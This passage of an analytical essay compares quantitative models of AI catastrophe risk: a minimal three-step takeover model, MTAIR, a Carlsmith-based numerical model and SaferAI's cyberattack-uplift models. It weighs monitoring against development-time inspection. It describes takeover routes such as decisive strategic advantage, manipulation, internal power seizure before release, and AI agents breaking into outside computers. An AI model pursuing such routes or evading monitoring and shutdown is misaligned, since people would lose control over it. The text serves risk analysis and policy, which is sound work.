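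The base model belongs with these idealised models, since it is about developers, AI systems and the people who might stop them. The economic model in which an AI kills everyone and takes their goods is closer to the disputed kind. It refutes the claim that textbook economics guarantees peaceful trade, because one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about what a theory implies. But Fumagalli's point seems right about whether a real AI could ever be in that position, because that depends on facts that aren't in the model, such as whether an attack would work and what the AI would lose by it.

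Showing that a catastrophe is possible also establishes almost nothing about its probability, since it could have a 3% chance or a 0.003% chance. The incidents of 2026 prove more firmly than any model could that AI agents can break into an outside organisation's computers, but we can't infer from them how often agents would do so. A government that pays for monitoring only when the risk is at least 2% can't decide from a proof of possibility, because many disasters are possible and it can't afford to guard against them all.

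## Comparing a minimal model with richer analyses

Larger models differ in what they add to a small one. MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) adds routes to catastrophe. Its quantitative successor mostly adds opinions about one route. The cyberattack models from SaferAI, the organisation behind Touzet and colleagues' paper, add detail to each step.

### MTAIR's routes to catastrophe

The original MTAIR is a diagram of how disputed claims about AI risk bear on one another. Its misalignment module covers futures in which advanced AI arises, nobody has aligned it beforehand, and people can't correct it along the way. Another module covers whether such a system would gather resources and learn to manipulate people.

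A third module covers decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to neutralise any opposition. One AI project could gain it before rivals appear or by beating existing rivals, or several projects could gain it as a coalition. Nobody knows how large a lead this would take, so the MTAIR team set an upper limit by considering a project that takes over most of the world through growth alone, by producing more than half of its output. If a project starts with 1% of world output and grows by 50% a year while everyone else grows by 3%, it passes the halfway mark after about 12 years. A project relying only on growth would therefore need a lead at least that long. One that also manipulated people might need far less. The team points out that Hitler took control of Germany mainly through politics, without owning half the economy.

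MTAIR stops at points of no return, states from which an existential catastrophe is very likely, because the catastrophe could take many forms. In some of these states, misaligned AI has a decisive advantage, or people with bad aims have one through AI that obeys them. In others, people lose control to many systems at once. The systems may pursue poor substitutes for what people want until it is too late to change course, or each may seek influence until together they hold power. They may also do exactly what their owners ask, while competition among the owners destroys most of what people value.

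The base model can't represent this last case, because its first step requires a misaligned system. However, it includes the possibility that people recover from a temporary loss of control, which MTAIR leaves out. So although MTAIR has many more parts, a government can't use it as it stands to choose between monitoring and preparing for recovery.

### The quantitative version

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a numerical model that Martin, Chrisman and Englander later built within the same project. The model has roughly 150 components, but its causal account consists only of Carlsmith's six premises, and much of the rest deals with disagreement.

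Open Philanthropy asked reviewers of Carlsmith's report for their own probabilities. When the model multiplies each reviewer's answers together, the median risk is 9.15%. The median falls below 1%, with a 10% chance of a figure above 15%, if the model instead fits a curve to all the answers to each question and draws from the six curves independently. Much of this drop probably comes from mixing optimists' answers with pessimists', as in the example of Aida and Bjorn.

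Martin and colleagues start from Carlsmith's estimates and make each one less certain. The median falls from 5% to about 0.75%, as in Bates's essay, but the mean hardly changes. They call the apparent gain in safety an illusion.

They also doubt that anyone should rely on a detailed story alone, so users can combine it with "outside views", which are judgements based on broad comparisons. One comparison is with humans, whose intelligence let them displace other animals. Another is with past predictions of disaster, some of which may have failed because forecasters underestimated how people would respond to a warning. Users rate how strongly these comparisons point to a catastrophe and decide how much weight to give them.

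The project ran into several difficulties. Two experts might answer the same question with 15% and 80%, while meteorologists rarely disagree that much about the chance of rain. Some reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's steps, so the model can't give an overall probability for them. The main arguments about AI risk use incompatible concepts, and counting the arguments on each side doesn't help because many share assumptions.

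Participants in a later workshop on the model found further problems with its premises. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, which doesn't fit well with a quiet takeover by manipulation and economic pressure. His third premise, that alignment is hard, can be true even if a careful company has built an aligned system, which might help to stop a careless company's misaligned one. Anyone estimating the later premises therefore has to average over worlds with and without such an aligned system. The participants suggested splitting the third premise in two, which would make this clearer but require another estimate.

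### SaferAI's cyberattack models

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out SaferAI's method in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
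4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on tests of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. In one, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its internet-facing software, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. These are their estimates without AI, with each step conditional on the one before:

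| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Enter the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Find the valuable data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
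| Keep control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |

The most likely values give 2,000 attempts a year, of which about 8%, or 160, get as far as sending data out. There would be one such attack in seven years if every input took its low value, and about 9,500 a year if every input took its high value. Neither extreme is likely, since the inputs would all have to be low or high together. The simulation therefore draws each input from a range thousands of times. Each draw takes all its inputs from one expert's estimates, to avoid mixing optimists and pessimists.

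The inputs are rough. Nobody publishes the number of failed attacks, so Murray and colleagues estimated attempts per group in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and chose 200. The 350 came from dividing about 35 successful attacks a year by an assumed success rate of 10%. If the true rate were 5%, the same 35 successes would imply 700 attempts. The simulation can't account for this link between attempts and success rate because it varies them separately.

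For step 5, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for this scenario, discussed them and revised them. Each expert had to estimate ten inputs at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the simulated ones.

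In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk. In the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, they appeared to reduce it. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the apparent reduction also arose because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates.

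Changing the range of an estimate can lower its mean even if the most likely value stays the same. The simulation represents each quantity with a curve whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the ends of the range and m is the most likely value. If the number of groups runs from 1 to 40 and is most likely 10, the mean is 13.5. If someone thinks AI makes no difference and keeps 10 as the most likely value, but gives a range of 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10, and AI seems to have removed about a quarter of the attackers. The neutral-value check would catch this error, since an AI system that changes nothing should leave the risk unchanged.

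### Searching for hazards and setting thresholds

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) put more effort into finding scenarios. Their framework adapts probabilistic risk assessment, which is used for nuclear reactors, to AI. Murray and colleagues describe the assessor as going systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, then tracing paths from each hazard to harm. They think this could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The formula for likelihood is still as short as the base model, covering whether a capability exists, whether someone misuses it and whether harm follows.

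The framework places likelihoods in bands that span orders of magnitude. The wide bands reflect how poor the data are, but they make similar measures hard to compare. If one band ran from 1% to 10%, it would include both the base model's 3% and the 1.5% with monitoring.

Jackson and colleagues have also proposed a Bayesian network for setting risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which somebody has to act. A network suits this purpose because entering a new test result updates the probabilities of everything connected to it. With the base model, the analyst has to decide which numbers to change.

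### How to compare two models

To compare a small model with a larger one, the analyst can work through four steps:

1. Make sure that both models cover the same outcome, period and conditions.
2. Find the part of the larger model that corresponds to each variable in the small one.
3. Remove the larger model's additions one at a time, by setting each to its neutral value.
4. Record whether each removal changes the estimate, the ranking of measures or the decision.

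The first step can explain much of a disagreement. The reviewers' median of 9.15% is about three times the base model's 3%, but Carlsmith's question runs to 2070 and the base model stops at 2050. If the risk were spread evenly from 2022, when the reviewers answered, 9.15% by 2070 would be about 5.4% by 2050. That assumption is crude, but comparing 5.4% with 3% gives a better estimate of how much the models differ.

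Some outcomes can't be matched across models. SaferAI's models give expected losses in dollars per year, which can't sensibly be converted into a probability that people permanently lose control. Murray and colleagues also warn that the models probably underestimate rare, extreme losses. The analyst can use the ransomware model to check a component of step 2, such as how easily an attacker spreads through a network, but she can't check her total against it.

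The second step shows where the models only appear to match. Here is the base model beside MTAIR:

| Base model | Nearest part of MTAIR | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: developers widely deploy a misaligned system | Misaligned AI arises and people can't correct it | No requirement of wide deployment |
| Step 2: it gains power and nobody stops it | Influence-seeking and decisive strategic advantage | Includes coalitions, and people who misuse obedient AI |
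| Step 3: the loss is irreversible | None | MTAIR leaves out recovery |

If the analyst copied an estimate of decisive strategic advantage into step 2, she would include futures in which the AI is perfectly obedient. She would also have to change step 3, because in MTAIR such an advantage already leads to a point of no return.

For the third step, she needs a version of the larger model that she can run. Martin and colleagues put theirs online so others could change the inputs. If the larger model exists only as a diagram or a table of results, she may have to rebuild the relevant part herself.

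### When a new pathway reverses the ranking

Suppose the government can afford only one of two measures. Measure A is monitoring deployed systems, which halves the probability of step 2 and lowers the risk in the base model from 3% to 1.5%. Measure B is inspecting AI systems throughout their development, which lowers the probability of step 1 from 0.3 to 0.2 and the risk to 2%. In the base model, A is therefore the better choice.

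Another team's larger model adds the pathway in which a system seizes power inside the company before release. They give it a probability of 4%, independent of the first pathway. Monitoring deployed systems does nothing about it, but inspection during development halves it. The totals are now:

- With neither measure: 1 − 0.97 × 0.96 = 6.9%
- With A: 1 − 0.985 × 0.96 = 5.4%
- With B: 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 4.0%

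The ranking has reversed, although the original pathway is the same in both models. A is still better at preventing the catastrophes it was designed to prevent, but B also prevents some that the base model left out.

The larger model also includes an emergency shutdown that stops a quarter of the takeovers by deployed systems. The analyst removes the two additions separately and then together:

| Version | Neither measure | With A | With B | Better measure |
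|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full larger model | 6.2% | 5.1% | 3.5% | B |
| Without shutdowns | 6.9% | 5.4% | 4.0% | B |
| Without the new pathway | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.5% | A |
| Without either | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | A |

Adding the new pathway to the model changes both the risk estimate and the ranking of the two measures, whereas adding shutdowns changes only the estimate. Without either measure, the risk is above the government's 2% threshold in every row, so the government should act whichever version of the model is right. But it needs to know about the new pathway to choose what to do.

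Choosing between A and B doesn't require precise estimates, however. With the other numbers unchanged, A and B are equally good when the new pathway has a probability of about 1%. At the 0.4% the analyst tried earlier, A is still better. So she can stop arguing with the other team about whether the figure is 4%, and look for evidence about whether it is above or below 1%. If it is 4%, B is the better choice even if it prevents only about an eighth of those catastrophes instead of half.

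### What detail adds and what it costs

The government could not have told from the base model's numbers that A was the wrong choice. More careful estimates of the model's three steps would only have made A look better supported.

Evaluating some measures also requires a mechanism that a small model doesn't include. SaferAI counts attackers and attempts separately because AI could attract new criminals or make existing ones faster, and different measures might help in each case. Detail can reveal a bottleneck too. In SaferAI's scenario of an attack on large infrastructure, the simulated experts thought the AI of 2025 offered little help with sophisticated exploits, but they expected much more from a system that could complete every task in the tests. A defender who saw only the overall chance of success couldn't tell that so much depended on one skill.

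But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that adding detail has drawbacks. An expert who estimates the chance that a state gets into a network can draw on everything she knows, including routes she couldn't list. If the model splits that event into specific routes, it will leave some out. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for each part, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could happen.

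For this reason, the cyberattack models are less detailed than they could have been. The team considered drawing a tree of every path through a typical company's network, but decided that no network was typical and that nobody could supply all the estimates the tree would need. They used the broad categories of MITRE ATT&CK instead. They also left out a leak term and defenders' responses, so even models this detailed don't give a reliable bound.

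Experts' time was the tightest limit. Nine of the 43 specialists the team approached agreed to take part, and a single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. Human experts therefore estimated the effect of AI in only one of nine scenarios. Jackson and colleagues' warning about the number of pairs of parameters is another reason to keep a model small.

Some evidence suggests that careful review can catch bad inputs. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. But he was only one reviewer, and his field has decades of recorded attacks. A reviewer of the base model would have much less evidence to help them notice if somebody changed the 0.5 in step 3 to 0.7.

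Adding pathways seems easier to justify than dividing steps. Adding a missing pathway can reverse a decision even if the analyst can only roughly estimate its probability. Dividing a step helps only if a measure acts on one of the parts or there is separate evidence about them.

### When to keep several models

Keeping two models is sometimes better than combining them. Martin and colleagues couldn't settle whether catastrophe requires many things to go wrong or survival requires many things to go right. They think an analyst should be uncertain about this too, and suggest building a model of each kind and comparing them in detail. Merging the two into one list of steps would force the analyst to choose one of these views. SaferAI's method and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harm are also best kept separate, since Murray and colleagues don't claim that SaferAI's method works for diffuse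 harms that cascade over time.

The obvious way to get one answer from two models is to average them. Suppose the government gives equal weight to the base model and to the version with the new pathway but no shutdowns. The average risk is 3.5% with A and 3.0% with B, so the government should choose B. B has the lower average risk as long as the larger model gets a weight of at least about 25%.

Averaging assumes that both models describe the same outcome and period, and that each model's weight is the probability that it is right. If both leave out the same pathway, the average leaves it out too. The weights also have to account for models that are nearly copies of one another. Suppose three colleagues each publish the base model with one step split in two. Four of the five models now give a lower risk with A. With equal weights, the average risk is 2.3% with A and 2.4% with B, so the government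 would switch to A without having learned anything new about the world.

Giving weight to an outside view can also count evidence twice. If the detailed model gives 9% and the outside view gives 1%, an average weighted three to one toward the detailed model gives 7%. Participants in the workshop on the quantitative model preferred equal weights, which would give 5%. But if an expert had already lowered her estimates because past predictions of disaster failed, averaging in the outside view would count that evidence again. The analyst should ask whether the experts have already made this adjustment before applying another.

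### Agreeing on what to do

People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can still agree about which measure is better. Suppose two officials accept the structure with the new pathway. One gives the two pathways probabilities of 0.3% and 0.4%, for a total risk of 0.7%. The other gives them 30% and 40%, for a total risk of 58%. If they agree about the proportions by which A and B reduce each pathway's probability, both will prefer B. B lowers the first official's total to 0.4% and the second's to 36%, while A lowers them only to 0.55% and 49%.

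Martin and colleagues describe a model that helped opponents agree on a plan. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with the oil platforms off Santa Barbara. The model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, aims and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations ended up supporting the same plan, which California then made law. This is only modest evidence that the approach would work for AI risk, because oil platforms are much easier to study than future AI. But it suggests that helping opponents agree on a plan is a reasonable aim for a model that many people will never fully believe.

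Agreement on a ranking doesn't settle whether the measures are worth funding. The first official's total is below the 2% threshold, so she wouldn't pay for either one unless the government had already set the money aside.

Rankings can also be wrong when some inputs are estimated less accurately than others. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think that comparisons may still be useful for setting priorities. This is probably true of many comparisons, but not all. Their method measures each input's contribution to AI's effect by the logarithm of its increase. Suppose AI really multiplies the number of attackers by four and doubles their chance of success. The extra attackers then account for two thirds of the effect. If simulated experts put the first multiplier 70% too low, at 1.2, the extra attackers seem to account for only about a fifth, and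 a government that trusted this ranking would prioritize the wrong input.

### When to stop extending

Murray and colleagues stop dividing a step once an expert can estimate it and the model includes each way AI could affect it. They also leave a step whole if there are good data on it but not on its parts. They don't add steps that an attack could succeed without, steps whose failure an earlier step already covers, or steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path.

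These rules limit the detail within a pathway. To decide whether to add a pathway or another factor, the analyst can use the results of the comparison:

- Add it if a plausible value would change the decision or the ranking of measures.
- Leave it in the register of omissions if it changes only the estimate, and test it again together with the other omissions.
- Stop refining its probability once the whole plausible range is on one side of the value at which the decision changes.
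- Stop adding factors when the experts can no longer give each estimate proper attention, unless one of the new factors could change the decision.

In the example, the analyst should add the pathway before release, because its plausible range runs from 0.4% to 4% and the ranking changes at about 1%. She can leave shutdowns in the register for now. She doesn't need to divide the new pathway into ten steps as SaferAI did for ransomware. If new evidence narrows the range to 2–4%, B is the better measure across that whole range, and she can stop the analysis.
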